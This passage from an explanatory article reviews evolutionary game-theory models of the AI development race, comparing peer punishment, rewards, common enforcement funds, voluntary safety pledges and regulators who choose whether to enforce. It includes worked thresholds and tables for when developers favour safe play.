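A lone violator among punishers earns about 19 while they earn 51, and its strategy takes over only about once in 131,000 attempts. But as long as nobody violates, punishers earn the same as SAFE developers who never punish, so the strategy of never punishing can take over by chance, which happens once in 100 attempts. After that, nobody punishes violations, and a lone violator's strategy takes over once in 18 attempts.

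The population moves from UNSAFE back to punishment much more slowly. A lone punisher among violators earns less than they do because it slows itself down and still loses. Its strategy takes over about once in 22,700 attempts, so the population stays UNSAFE for most of the cycle.

If every SAFE developer had to be a punisher, the population would, by the same formulas, spend about 85% of the time in the all-punisher state. When developers can also comply without punishing, this falls to less than 1%. Strong sanctions that take little from the punisher avoid most of this problem because they speed up the population's return to the all-punisher state. A lone punisher who can beat violators to the prize takes over the population in about 42% of attempts.

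### Over-regulation at low risk

Strong sanctions that take little from the developer imposing them also suppress UNSAFE play where the developers would jointly earn more from it. At a disaster risk of 0.2 and s = 1.5, the race is in the innovation zone. Two UNSAFE developers earn about 62 each per round, and two SAFE developers earn 51 each. With the sanction that takes 0.2 from the developer imposing it and 1 from its target, the population is UNSAFE only 5% of the time.

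Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although no regulator is involved. It happens because the punisher takes the prize from the violator, so the punisher's advantage no longer depends on a disaster. At s = 1.5, a punisher who loses only 0.2 and still wins passes the test at every level of risk, including zero.

Equal sanctions avoid this problem, because even the strongest pass the test only above 1 − 1/s, where the dilemma zone begins. A sanction strong enough to protect safety reliably is therefore also likely to apply where, by the developers' own accounts, it does harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues later tried to avoid this by letting developers sanction only those who had broken a safety pledge.

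### Rewarding safe rivals instead

Developers could also help one another. Han and colleagues add a rewarder, which always plays SAFE and raises a SAFE rival's speed by s_β at a cost of s_α to its own. This stands for support, exchanged knowledge or lent staff. Two rewarders who meet each advance 1 + s_β − s_α steps per round, so half the prize is worth B(1 + s_β − s_α)/(2W) to each of them. The rewarder does nothing to an UNSAFE rival and loses to it as any SAFE developer would. Rewarders pass the test against violators when

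p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

A reward lowers the threshold only if it raises the recipient's payoff by more than it reduces the giver's. If the two amounts are equal, a reward leaves the threshold unchanged, but a punishment that reduces both developers' payoffs equally can still improve safety.

Rewarders are highly vulnerable to SAFE developers who accept help without giving any. In one of the settings that Han and colleagues examine, giving a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3. Two rewarders then advance 2.5 steps per round, faster than violators, who advance 1.5. But a SAFE developer who gives no reward advances 4 steps against a rewarder, while the rewarder moves backwards. The non-rewarder earns about 400 per round and the rewarder earns 1, so rewarders disappear almost as soon as they have taken over.

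Rewarders can still make the population safer, because SAFE developers replace them. The population moves from UNSAFE developers to rewarders, then quickly to SAFE developers who don't reward, and eventually back to UNSAFE. At a disaster risk of 0.75, Han and colleagues find less UNSAFE behaviour with these rewards than with punishments of the same cost and effect (about 20% versus 31% by their formulas). Elsewhere in the dilemma zone, punishment does at least as well, and rewards do better only if they are both costly and highly efficient.

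When punishers and rewarders are both present, punishers accept help from rewarders and give none back. Rewarders die out, and the results are about the same as with punishment alone.

In the innovation zone, rewards don't cause over-regulation. SAFE developers displace rewarders, violators then displace SAFE developers, and the population stays mostly UNSAFE, which gives developers the higher payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk of a technology is still unknown, but that strong sanctions may work better if the risk is known early to be high, as with new aircraft, medical products or biotechnology.

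Rewards do no harm at low risk because they change almost nothing there. They also change little in the dilemma zone, unless the benefit of help far exceeds the burden of providing it. The argument for rewards is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a policymaker who doesn't know the risk would be choosing a measure that may do little good if the risk turns out to be high.

### Who pays for the punishment

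The SAFE developer who never punishes is a second-order free rider. Cooperation researchers have studied second-order free riding for much longer than AI modellers have, mostly with the public goods game, where members of a group decide whether to contribute to a joint project. The total grows by some factor and the group shares it, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each member gains most by letting the others contribute. A free rider in this game corresponds to an UNSAFE developer.

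Punishing free riders is itself a public good, because everybody benefits from the contributions it secures but only the punishers lose payoff by doing it. Members could also punish those who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on. In *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) point out that each further level makes offenders harder to recognise, because a member who contributes, punishes free riders and shirks only at the last level looks almost the same as one who never shirks.

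Punishers are even harder to recognize when everybody contributes, because they have nobody to punish and behave exactly like contributors who would never punish. Their share can then shrink by chance until free riders return, as in the AI race. Sasaki and colleagues note that a few remaining free riders therefore help to preserve cooperation, since punishing them reveals who is willing to punish. Peer punishers also risk retaliation, which is another reason to leave punishment to others.

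### A common fund

Members can avoid the recognition problem by paying in advance into a common fund for enforcement, much as people pay towards a police force, whereas peer punishers sanction offenders themselves. Communities have used such arrangements to manage mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries, sometimes by hiring an enforcer.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two systems in a population of 100 that forms groups of five. Each contributor pays 1, which is tripled and split equally among the other four members. Each member earns 2 if everybody contributes and 0 if nobody does. Players can also stay out and earn 1 whatever the others do.

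A fund member pays an extra 0.7 before the game starts, and every member in the group adds 0.7 to the fine on each free rider. A peer punisher pays 0.7 for each free rider it fines, and each fine is 0.7. Players always copy someone who earns more and explore only rarely. The long-run results depend mainly on whether the fund also fines contributors who haven't paid into it:

| Enforcement available | Non-payers not fined | Non-payers fined |
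|---|---|---|
| Fund only | Fund members hold the population 14% of the time; free riders, non-participants and non-paying contributors 29% each | Fund members, 100% |
| Peer punishment only | Peer punishers, 94% | Peer punishers, 94% |
| Both | Peer punishers, 95%; fund members, 0.3% | Fund members, 100% |

In the row for peer punishment alone, "non-payers" means contributors who don't punish.

If contributors aren't fined for skipping the fee, those who skip it always save 0.7, even when there are no free riders, so others imitate them until the fund is empty. In a population of peer punishers, a contributor who doesn't punish saves nothing until a free rider appears, and its strategy can take over only by chance. Peer punishment is therefore the more stable of the two systems if nobody sanctions second-order free riders.

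Fining shirkers, who contribute to the project but not to punishment, reverses the ranking. A fund has a list of who has paid, so it can identify non-payers even when everyone contributes to the project. It also fines peer punishers, since they haven't paid in either. Peer punishers can recognise a shirker only when there is a free rider to punish. Exploration is so rare here that free riders, peer punishers and shirkers are never in the population together, so fining shirkers makes no difference in the peer row.

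Fund members earn 1.3 each after paying the fee, whereas peer punishers in a fully cooperative population earn 2. Sigmund and colleagues write that "efficiency is traded for stability." Under peer punishment, cooperation breaks down if players switch strategy at random about 1% of the time, while a fund that fines non-payers tolerates considerably more random switching. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) reports that most subjects in a laboratory experiment also chose the fund when it fined non-payers.

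### Why the option to stay out matters

In the game of Sigmund and colleagues, peer punishers make up the population 94% of the time. In the AI race with an equal sanction, they do so less than 1% of the time at a disaster risk of 0.65. In both models, non-punishers replace punishers by chance once in 100 attempts, so the difference must have another cause.

Punishers can establish themselves because players have the option to stay out. In the public goods game, players earn 0 if everyone free rides, while a player who stays out earns 1, so players soon copy those who stay out and few remain in the project. Groups are then small, and a few contributors who end up in the same group do better than everyone outside. This gives punishers repeated chances to become established. Sigmund and colleagues find that if participation is compulsory, free riders take over permanently, with or without a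 punishment fund.

The AI race has no such exit. Two UNSAFE developers earn 27 per round at a disaster risk of 0.65, and neither has anything better to switch to. An exit helps in this model only if the outsider's earnings don't depend on what the others do, but a company that decides not to build advanced AI may still lose its market to an unsafe winner or suffer from the winner's disaster. The compulsory version of the game is probably the closer comparison, and in that version neither kind of punishment gets started.

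### Funds among neighbours

Sigmund's players meet at random and can copy anyone. In other models, players occupy a square grid, where each belongs to five overlapping groups of five and copies only its neighbours. Players of the same type then form clusters, and different types compete where their clusters meet. Every player must participate in these grid models.

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, found that a fund can survive on the grid even if it never fines contributors who do not pay into it. These non-paying contributors still displace fund members, but slowly and only where the two types touch. Free riders displace the non-paying contributors, and fund members displace the free riders. This cycle keeps all three types on the grid.

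Higher fines can backfire in this cycle. When contributions are doubled and fund membership costs 0.01, a small fine has no effect, a larger one lets fund members coexist with free riders, and a still larger one lets fund members take over completely. Beyond that point, contributors who don't pay into the fund reappear and the number of fund members falls as the fine rises, because the heavier fine weakens the free riders who had kept those contributors' numbers down.

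The fund usually dies out when peer punishers are added to the grid. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, compared two strengths of peer punishment. In the strong version, every punisher bears the full cost of punishing each free rider and imposes the full fine. In the weak version, the cost and the fine are a quarter as large. The fund died out against strong peer punishment but survived against the weak version in some conditions, mostly when the cost of punishment was low.

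For some costs and fines, combining peer punishment with a punishment fund was worse than having only one of them. Fund members alone could drive back free riders, but a single peer punisher or non-paying contributor in their territory could displace them because it avoided the fee. If peer punishment was then too weak to hold that territory, free riders took all of it. Developers who sanction rivals themselves but decline to support a joint body could undermine enforcement in the same way.

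### Keeping a fund solvent

A fund also has to cover its costs. The grid model of Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc omits this constraint, since one member in a group is enough to fine every free rider there in full. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, includes it by subtracting the cost of punishing everyone who owes a fine from the members' payments. The fund is solvent if the balance isn't negative.

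Each member pays β into the fund, which here is a fee and has nothing to do with the strength of selection. Free riders pay a fine of γ. Contributors who don't pay into the fund are guilty of less and pay only a fraction of this fine, δγ. Both types contribute equally to the project, so membership is the cheaper choice exactly when

δγ > β

The fine for not paying must exceed the fee, and Perc's simulations closely match this condition. The fee was 1, and the fine for non-payers was half the fine for free riders. The tipping point was a free riders' fine of 2, which made the fine for non-payers equal to the fee. When free riders were fined 1.99, non-payers eliminated the fund's members, and when they were fined 2.01, the members eliminated the non-payers.

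The fund stays solvent far more easily with ordinary free riders than with non-payers. In one setting it stayed solvent with free riders on up to half of the grid, but it was never solvent in a stable population that contained any non-payers. Perc concludes that non-payers, also called second-order free riders, are the greater threat. The contrast is partly a product of the model, in which members and non-payers can't coexist for long, so a stable population with non-payers has no members left to finance the fund. Perc acknowledges that the sudden switch comes from simplified assumptions and that the two can coexist in real life.

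For AI developers, the condition δγ > β means that the fund must be able to fine a company that takes every safety precaution but won't pay for enforcement. A voluntary industry association would find this difficult, because a company that objects to the fine can resign. Sigmund and colleagues show that such a power can spread by imitation without anyone imposing it, but they leave open how members set up the fund and who oversees its enforcers.

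Rewards may help to start a punishment fund. Fund members rarely establish themselves in very large populations, even if players can stay out, because second-order free riders undercut them from the start. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) therefore adds a matching fund that rewards contributors, including those who also pay for punishment. The rewards moved the population from free riding to a punishment fund and then disappeared, while fines on non-payers kept the fund going. In the AI race, SAFE developers likewise replace rewarders, but violators eventually return because there is no punishment fund to take over from the rewarders.

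## Sanctions imposed by an outside institution that always enforces

An outside institution doesn't have to recruit members before it can punish anyone, as a common fund does, because developers have no say in whether it exists. Han and colleagues add such an institution to a model of the AI race in their paper on voluntary safety commitments, published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They argue that punishing every unsafe developer will enforce too much safety, and that the institution should punish only those who promised to be safe and then weren't.

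### What the institution does

Like a peer punisher, the institution slows developers that play UNSAFE, cutting their speed from s to s − s_β. It detects and punishes every violation. The institution is not a member of the population, so it has no payoff and no developer copies it. Han and colleagues leave its costs to future work.

| | Peer punishment | Outside institution |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The punisher, who loses speed s_α | Nobody in the model |
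| Who can free-ride | SAFE developers who never punish | Nobody |
| Who detects violations | The rival, who sees each UNSAFE round | The institution, which sees everything |
| When two UNSAFE developers meet | Nobody punishes | The institution slows both |
| What the model assumes away | False accusations, retaliation, attacks for commercial gain | Running costs, missed violations, leniency, bribery |

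These differences have a large effect in the earlier race with s = 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.65 and a strength of selection of 0.01. With peer punishers who give up 1 unit of speed to take 1 from a violator, the population was UNSAFE 99% of the time. If an institution takes the same 1 unit from violators and nothing from anyone else, that share falls to practically zero under the same formulas.

One reason is that the SAFE developer keeps its full speed. It moves at speed 1 while the violator moves at 0.5, so it wins the prize after 100 rounds and earns about 102 per round. The peer punisher in the same position came to a standstill and earned −1. The other reason is that SAFE developers no longer differ in whether they punish. In the peer model, non-punishers drifted in among the punishers and left the population open to violators.

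The institution does better because the modellers assume it can enforce at no loss to itself, while peers must give up some of their own payoff to do the same. The result therefore isn't evidence that institutions enforce better than peers.

### How large the sanction has to be

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how strong the institution's sanction must be. It ignores revenue and safety costs because they are small beside the prize. As long as the violator is still faster than its SAFE rival, it wins the prize as before and only takes longer. The earlier threshold of 1 − 1/(3s) then applies at the reduced speed, and imitation favours SAFE when

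p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β))

Once the violator is slower than its rival, the SAFE developer takes the whole prize, and imitation favours SAFE whatever the disaster risk. For s = 2 this gives:

| Speed taken from the violator | Violator's speed | Disaster risk above which imitation favours SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67, or almost any risk if the sanction starts in the first round |
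| 1.5 | 0.5 | any risk |

With a sanction of 1, the result depends on when the institution acts. If it acts only after seeing an UNSAFE round, the violator has already gained a step on its rival, keeps that lead to the end and wins the whole prize. If it acts from the start, the two finish together and share the prize. If the sanction is slightly above 1, the violator loses in both cases.

At s = 2, developers jointly earn more from SAFE only when the disaster risk is above 0.5. At a risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE developers would earn about 82 each per round and two SAFE ones 51, but a sanction slightly above 1 still enforces SAFE. This fits the AI modellers' definition of over-regulation.

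A weak sanction can also do harm. At a risk of 0.6, the developers would be better off SAFE, but a sanction of 0.5 is too weak to make them switch. They remain UNSAFE, and each earns about 31 per round instead of the 41 it would earn without a sanction. Judging by these earnings, the sanction slows the race without making it safer.

So the sanction must be larger than s − 1, the violator's lead per round. This condition does not depend on the disaster risk, although that risk and s together determine whether enforcing SAFE is worthwhile. A fixed sanction therefore stops violations only in slow enough races, whether or not the violations are dangerous. At s = 3, a sanction of 1 still lets the violator move at speed 2. It lowers the imitation threshold only from a disaster risk of 0.89 to 0.83, while SAFE is jointly better from 0.67 upwards.

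The published simulations fit this account. When Han and colleagues reduce s_β from 1 to 0.5, they find less over-regulation at low risk and weaker results in the dilemma zone.

An institution could sanction violators without knowing s by setting their final speed. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a regulator that slows an unsafe company to a fraction of the safe speed, usually half, for example through extra security checks. They consider a complete ban implausible because companies with a strong foothold in a market are hard to remove. Slowing violators this way works however large their speed advantage was, so if it never failed it would enforce SAFE everywhere, including where the developers gain from risk.

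### Why not punish only when it helps?

One remedy is to sanction violators only in the dilemma zone, but the institution would then have to know both the disaster risk and the speed advantage before the race is over. Han and colleagues doubt that it can. They cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that nobody can predict a technology's effects well until people use it widely, and that by then it is difficult to control.

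They also worry that strict rules could discourage investment in new directions and burden start-ups more than large companies, which would leave the market to a few firms. The model's payoffs include neither effect, because all developers are alike and none decides whether to invest.

*Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of work by Han, Santos and colleagues, proposes letting developers choose whether they can be sanctioned. It maps unsafe behaviour under three regimes: no sanctions, sanctions on all developers, and sanctions only on those who make a safety pledge. Sanctioning all developers reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and also in the innovation zone, where developers earn more from taking risks. Sanctioning only pledgers reduces it only in the dilemma zone.

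### The pledge

Before the race starts, each developer can offer to play SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both offer. The institution sanctions a developer that signs and then plays UNSAFE, but not one that plays UNSAFE after refusing to sign. Han and colleagues call the first behaviour dishonest and the second honest. Signing may also reduce a developer's payoff by ε per round, because committing means giving up other choices.

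There are five strategies. AS stands for a developer that is disposed to be safe and AU for one that is always unsafe, while "in" and "out" show whether it offers to sign:

| Strategy | Offers to sign | Plays if both sign | Plays if there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE, and doesn't punish | UNSAFE |
| AS-out | No | – | SAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | UNSAFE (cheats) | UNSAFE |
| AU-out | No | – | UNSAFE |
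| PS | Yes | SAFE, and punishes a cheat | UNSAFE |

The model includes PS, the strategy that punishes cheats, only when peers do the enforcing. With an institution, AS-in is enough, because the institution slows any cheat that an honest signatory meets. Under peer enforcement, AS-in is a second-order free rider, because it benefits from the sanctions PS players impose without imposing any itself.

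The last column matters because a developer that is willing to sign acts safely only when its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, both cut corners.

### Why pledging works in the model

Suppose that honest signatories compete with refusers for imitators. Two signatories who meet both play SAFE. In any pair that includes a refuser, both developers play UNSAFE and earn the same payoff. Signatories therefore do better than refusers when an all-SAFE race gives a higher payoff than an all-UNSAFE one, which for a large prize means a disaster risk above 1 − 1/s. Imitation thus favours SAFE only where the developers as a group gain from it, without anyone having to estimate the risk and choose a policy to match. At s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, developers in a SAFE pair earn 51 each and those in an UNSAFE pair earn 31 each, so signing spreads. At a risk of 0.2, those in an UNSAFE pair earn 62 each,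 and refusing spreads.

A developer that copies its rival's last move reacts one round too late to win the prize. A rival's refusal to sign the pledge warns the signatory before the first round, so the signatory can play UNSAFE from the start and never falls behind.

It would fail if signatories played SAFE against everybody, because an unsanctioned refuser would then take the prize from them and the ordinary threshold of 1 − 1/(3s) would apply again. Han and colleagues ran a variant in which non-punishing safe signatories play SAFE with or without an agreement, and report similar levels of safety. But the punishers in that variant still play UNSAFE when a co-player refuses the agreement.

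The sanction has the narrower purpose of stopping cheats. Without it, an AU-in developer would sign the agreement and then win the prize while its rival slowed down.

### Results by zone

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers with s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and a selection strength of 1. The sanction takes 1 from the cheat, and a peer who imposes it loses either 0.3 or 1. Han and colleagues treat only the 0.3 case as efficient punishment.

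With both kinds of punishment, AU-out dominates in the innovation zone and PS dominates in the lower part of the dilemma zone. But when everybody is liable, efficient punishment suppresses UNSAFE play across much of the innovation zone, and inefficient punishment leaves much of the dilemma zone UNSAFE. These findings hold at selection strengths of 0.1 and 10.

The model's payoffs give the following shares of time in UNSAFE states, if signing costs nothing. The figures are calculated here from the rules above and don't appear in the paper:

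| Enforcement | Who is liable | Disaster risk 0.2 | Disaster risk 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers, losing 0.3 to take 1 | Everybody | 1% | 1% |
| Peers, losing 0.3 to take 1 | Signatories | 99% | 1% |
| Peers, losing 1 to take 1 | Everybody | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Peers, losing 1 to take 1 | Signatories | almost 100% | 67% |
| Institution, taking 1 | Everybody | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Institution, taking 1 | Signatories | almost 100% | almost 0% |

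The developers earn more when UNSAFE at a risk of 0.2 and when SAFE at a risk of 0.6. By that standard, the best results come from efficient peers and from the institution when only signatories are liable.

The 67% consists almost entirely of cheats. A peer that gives up all its speed to punish a cheat still loses the race, so punishers can't displace cheats directly. The population has to drift from cheating to open refusal before honest signatories can take over. Han and colleagues also find cheats when punishment is inefficient, and conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish, such as damaging the cheat's public reputation. A small cost of signing would reduce the 67% considerably, because it would fall on cheats but not on refusers.

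Han and colleagues report that at high risk AS-out takes over, the strategy of developers that are always safe and never sign. This is hard to reconcile with the model's rules, because signatories play UNSAFE against anyone who doesn't sign. At a risk of 0.7, a lone AS-out developer among punishers would lose every race and earn less than 1 per round while the punishers earned 51, so it is unclear how the strategy could spread. Compliance is the same whether punishers or AS-out developers take over, since both populations are SAFE. The policy lesson differs, however, because only the punishers rely on an agreement.

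### Why peers and an institution give similar results here

Han and colleagues find that enforcement by an institution produces results similar to peer enforcement. Most of the similarity comes from the pledge, because whether developers sign or refuse depends on the payoffs of all-SAFE and all-UNSAFE races, neither of which involves the enforcer. The enforcer affects only the contest between honest signatories and cheats. If peers lose little enough by punishing a cheat that they can still overtake it, honest signatories win that contest as reliably as they do under the institution.

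Institutional and peer punishment differ when punishment is costly or weak. When two cheats meet, the institution punishes both, since both have signed. With s = 2 and a sanction of 0.5, a cheat still moves at 1.5, faster than an honest rival, and at a risk of 0.6 cheats can displace honest signatories. But two cheats who meet earn only 31 each, because the institution slows both, while refusers earn 41. Refusers therefore replace cheats, honest signatories replace refusers, and the cycle repeats. Peer punishment doesn't put this pressure on cheats, because they don't punish each other.

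That cycle still leaves the population UNSAFE about 86% of the time at a risk of 0.6, mostly because refusers are slow to give way. Above a risk of about 0.67, a lone cheat no longer earns more than the honest signatories around it, and SAFE prevails. When everybody is liable, SAFE prevails under the same weak sanction only above a risk of 0.78. Pledges therefore extend safety to lower risks when the institution is weak. With a strong institution, they remove it at risks below 0.5, where the developers don't want it.

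All this assumes two developers per race. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more, but leave agreements among many developers to future work. Extending the model may be harder than they expect. With ten developers, for example, a single refuser releases the other nine if the agreement requires everyone to sign, but if the nine remain bound, the refuser outruns them and takes the prize.

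### Harm to people outside the race

Han and colleagues judge over-regulation only by the developers' own earnings. Adding harm to people outside the race takes a little algebra.

Suppose that an UNSAFE developer's disaster costs outsiders e times a SAFE developer's share of the prize, both measured per round. Two UNSAFE developers each earn (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), and each imposes an expected loss of p_r × eB/(2W) on outsiders. Two SAFE developers earn B/(2W) each and harm nobody. Counting everyone, SAFE is better when

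1 > (1 − p_r)s − p_r × e

which rearranges to

p_r > (s − 1)/(s + e)

With e = 0 this is the familiar 1 − 1/s. As outside harm grows, the threshold falls:

| Outside harm, e | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

If the harm is a fixed total that doesn't depend on how long the race lasts, the threshold falls a little faster, to 0.17 for s = 1.5 and e = 1. Outsiders may also benefit from the technology, which would raise the threshold. If they gain as much from a successful race as the developers do, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.25 for the same s and e.

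Developers don't bear the harm to outsiders, so it doesn't affect whom they copy. At s = 1.5, imitation still favours SAFE only when the risk is above 0.78. If the dilemma zone is redefined to include outsiders, it therefore grows from 0.33–0.78 to 0.20–0.78 when e is 1, and the added range was all previously in the innovation zone. Enforcing SAFE at a risk of 0.25 is over-regulation if only developers' payoffs count, since each developer loses about 7 per round, but each would otherwise impose an expected loss of 12.5 on other people.

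The same correction changes an example in *Both Eyes Open*. Purely to illustrate how beliefs about risk affect the case for regulation, Bova and colleagues suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes developers about four times as fast. Most of the probability then lies outside the dilemma zone, and regulation would mainly bring over-regulation. With s = 4, the joint threshold is 0.75, so a 50% risk of disaster counts as worth taking. If the harm to outsiders from a disaster equals twice a SAFE developer's share of the prize, the threshold drops to 0.50, and for any greater harm the example belongs in the dilemma zone.

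Bova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When they add outside harm worth 20% of society's benefit from having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, regulation improves welfare much more than it does without that harm. Once the harm is large enough, they no longer consider over-regulation an important concern and think more aggressive detection and larger incentives are justified. They also note that developers might be wrong to treat risk and speed as separate quantities. If faster development is more dangerous, many more of the plausible races fall in the dilemma zone, although they acknowledge that others dispute this view.

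The claim of over-regulation also depends on averaging earnings per round, without which there is hardly any innovation zone to protect.

### The case for pledges, and the reply

Han and colleagues present their scheme as an improvement on soft law, meaning codes of conduct, professional guidelines, private standards and other rules that governments can't enforce directly. Developers would still join voluntarily, but those who joined would accept a hard penalty for breaking their commitment. Everyone could also see from the signatures which developers intend to be safe. They argue that this freedom of choice protects useful risk-taking, because a developer that sees little danger can decline to sign and proceed without punishment.

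They also consider pledges easier to set up than the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which companies would promise in advance to share very large AI profits with society. They argue that the clause would need substantial new legal mechanisms, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce safety pledges. But they also write that developers may be spread across the world, so the enforcing institution is likely to be international. A contract between companies in rival countries would need a court that both obey, so the advantage of pledges may be smaller than they suggest.

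The claim that nobody needs to know the risk holds for the regulator, but the developers' payoffs already reflect the risk because they are averages that include disasters. In a real industry with few races and rare disasters, unsafe companies would look more successful until a disaster happened, and refusing to sign would spread at levels of risk where the model predicts that signing would spread.

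Bova and colleagues, who share an author with the pledge paper, object that voluntary safety agreements are "ignorant of externalities", meaning harm to third parties. This holds in the model, where developers sign if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, regardless of e. At s = 1.5 and e = 1, every race with a risk between 0.20 and 0.33 stays UNSAFE under a pledge system, though society would be better off if it were SAFE. At e = 5, this range widens to between 0.08 and 0.33.

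Harm that the signatories themselves would suffer does affect whether they sign a pledge. Suppose that a disaster at either developer wipes out both, perhaps because it provokes a public backlash against the whole industry. Two UNSAFE developers then keep their winnings only if neither has a disaster, which has probability (1 − p_r)² if the disasters are independent. SAFE becomes jointly better, and signing becomes attractive, when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/√s, which is 0.18 at s = 1.5. Whether a pledge system protects the public therefore depends on how much of the damage the industry itself suffers.

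A signatory abandons its own precautions when it meets a developer that refuses to sign. This threat makes refusal unprofitable in the dilemma zone, but carrying it out exposes outsiders to two unsafe developers when they might otherwise have faced one. Unconditional sanctions remove the refuser's advantage directly, so they don't require signatories to abandon their precautions.

Han and colleagues mention vaccines as a case their model doesn't yet cover. A company that cuts corners in clinical trials may finish first, but it can't sell the vaccine until an authority approves it, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product without approval. An authority that controls market access could withhold the prize, so it wouldn't need to slow anyone down. Judged by the developers' payoffs, it would over-regulate at low risk as much as any other strict enforcer. Outsiders would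 benefit because it would also cover companies that never signed an agreement.

Bova and colleagues assume that the government always invests in detecting violations. In their model, direct government regulation eliminates the dilemma zone but over-regulates outside it. They propose that a government set binding targets that account for outside harm, and that regulators also enforce any further agreements companies make among themselves. Pledges would then let the government keep its own incentives modest, which limits over-regulation, and better detection would make the pledges more believable.

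## Regulators who choose whether to enforce

The institution in the pledge model punishes every violation, and the government that Bova and colleagues describe always pays for detection. But enforcement requires staff, tests and legal work, so a regulator can save money by doing less of it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the regulator a player that can choose not to enforce. The paper's regulators include for-profit audit firms to which a government delegates enforcement.

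### Users, developers and regulators

The model has three populations. In each encounter, one user, one developer and one regulator meet. The user decides whether to adopt the developer's AI system. The developer plays SAFE, at an extra cost c_P, or UNSAFE. The regulator either enforces the rules, at a cost c_R, or does nothing. If the regulator enforces and the user has adopted an UNSAFE system, the developer pays a fine u and the regulator spends a further v on punishing it.

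| User | Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | SAFE | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Adopts | SAFE | Does nothing | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Adopts | UNSAFE | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Adopts | UNSAFE | Does nothing | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
| Refuses | SAFE | Enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| Refuses | SAFE | Does nothing | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
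| Refuses | UNSAFE | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| Refuses | UNSAFE | Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe system is worth b_U to the user, and an unsafe one is worth ε times that. At ε = 0.5 the user gets half the benefit, and at ε = −1 the harm is as large as the benefit would have been. The developer earns b_P from a sale. The regulator receives b_R whenever a user adopts. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which extends the model to four populations, gives a tax on sales as an example of this payment.

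In this model, developers don't race each other. A developer's earnings don't depend on how fast its rivals are, so the model has no speed advantage or speed penalty, and the sanction is an ordinary fine. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully capture competition between AI companies.

Players copy only members of their own population, so regulators imitate other regulators. The share of users who adopt is x, the share of developers who play SAFE is y and the share of regulators who enforce is z. With a single national regulator, z is easier to read as the share of cases in which that regulator acts. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the same three roles.

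### Why enforcement disappears

A regulator that enforces always pays c_R. It also pays v if the user has adopted and the developer is UNSAFE, which happens with probability x(1 − y). It receives b_R either way, so that term cancels. Its gain from enforcing, compared with doing nothing, is

−c_R − x(1 − y)v

Regulators who do nothing always earn more than those who enforce, whatever the other players do, so other regulators copy them and enforcement dies out. Enforcement is also most expensive when violations are most common, because there are then more developers to punish.

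The fine u doesn't appear in the regulator's gain. It appears in the developer's gain from playing SAFE, which is

−c_P + uxz

Once z has fallen to zero, SAFE costs c_P and avoids nothing, however large the fine.

A larger fine does deter violations for longer. Suppose that all users adopt, c_P and c_R are 0.5, and 90% of regulators enforce at first. A fine of 1.5 deters violations as long as more than a third of regulators enforce. Under the replicator equation, enforcement falls to that level within about 6 units of time. A fine ten times as large, 15, deters violations until only one regulator in thirty enforces, which takes about 11 units, less than twice as long.

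Whether users adopt then depends on ε. They all adopt if an unsafe system still benefits them, even though every developer is UNSAFE and no regulator enforces, and none adopt if it harms them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), the journal version of the preprint, keeps its main conclusion that safe AI that users trust requires regulators with an incentive to regulate effectively.

### Paying for each violator caught

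One such incentive is a reward, b_fo, for a regulator that catches an UNSAFE developer whose system users have adopted. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

The reward must exceed c_R + v, or enforcement never pays. At a regulation cost of 5, which Alalawi and colleagues use for technology that is hard to inspect, and with v at 0.5, it must exceed 5.5. (They also consider users who refuse AI when regulators have a bad reputation, which works differently.)

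When the reward is large enough, enforcement pays only while there are enough violators to catch. Take the values in the preprint's simulations: c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5. If all users adopt, a regulator gains by enforcing when fewer than two thirds of developers are SAFE. A developer gains by being SAFE when more than a third of regulators enforce. This produces a cycle:

| Developers who are SAFE | Regulators who enforce | What happens next |
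|---|---|---|
| Under 2/3 | Under 1/3 | Violations keep spreading, and regulators begin to enforce because there is plenty to catch |
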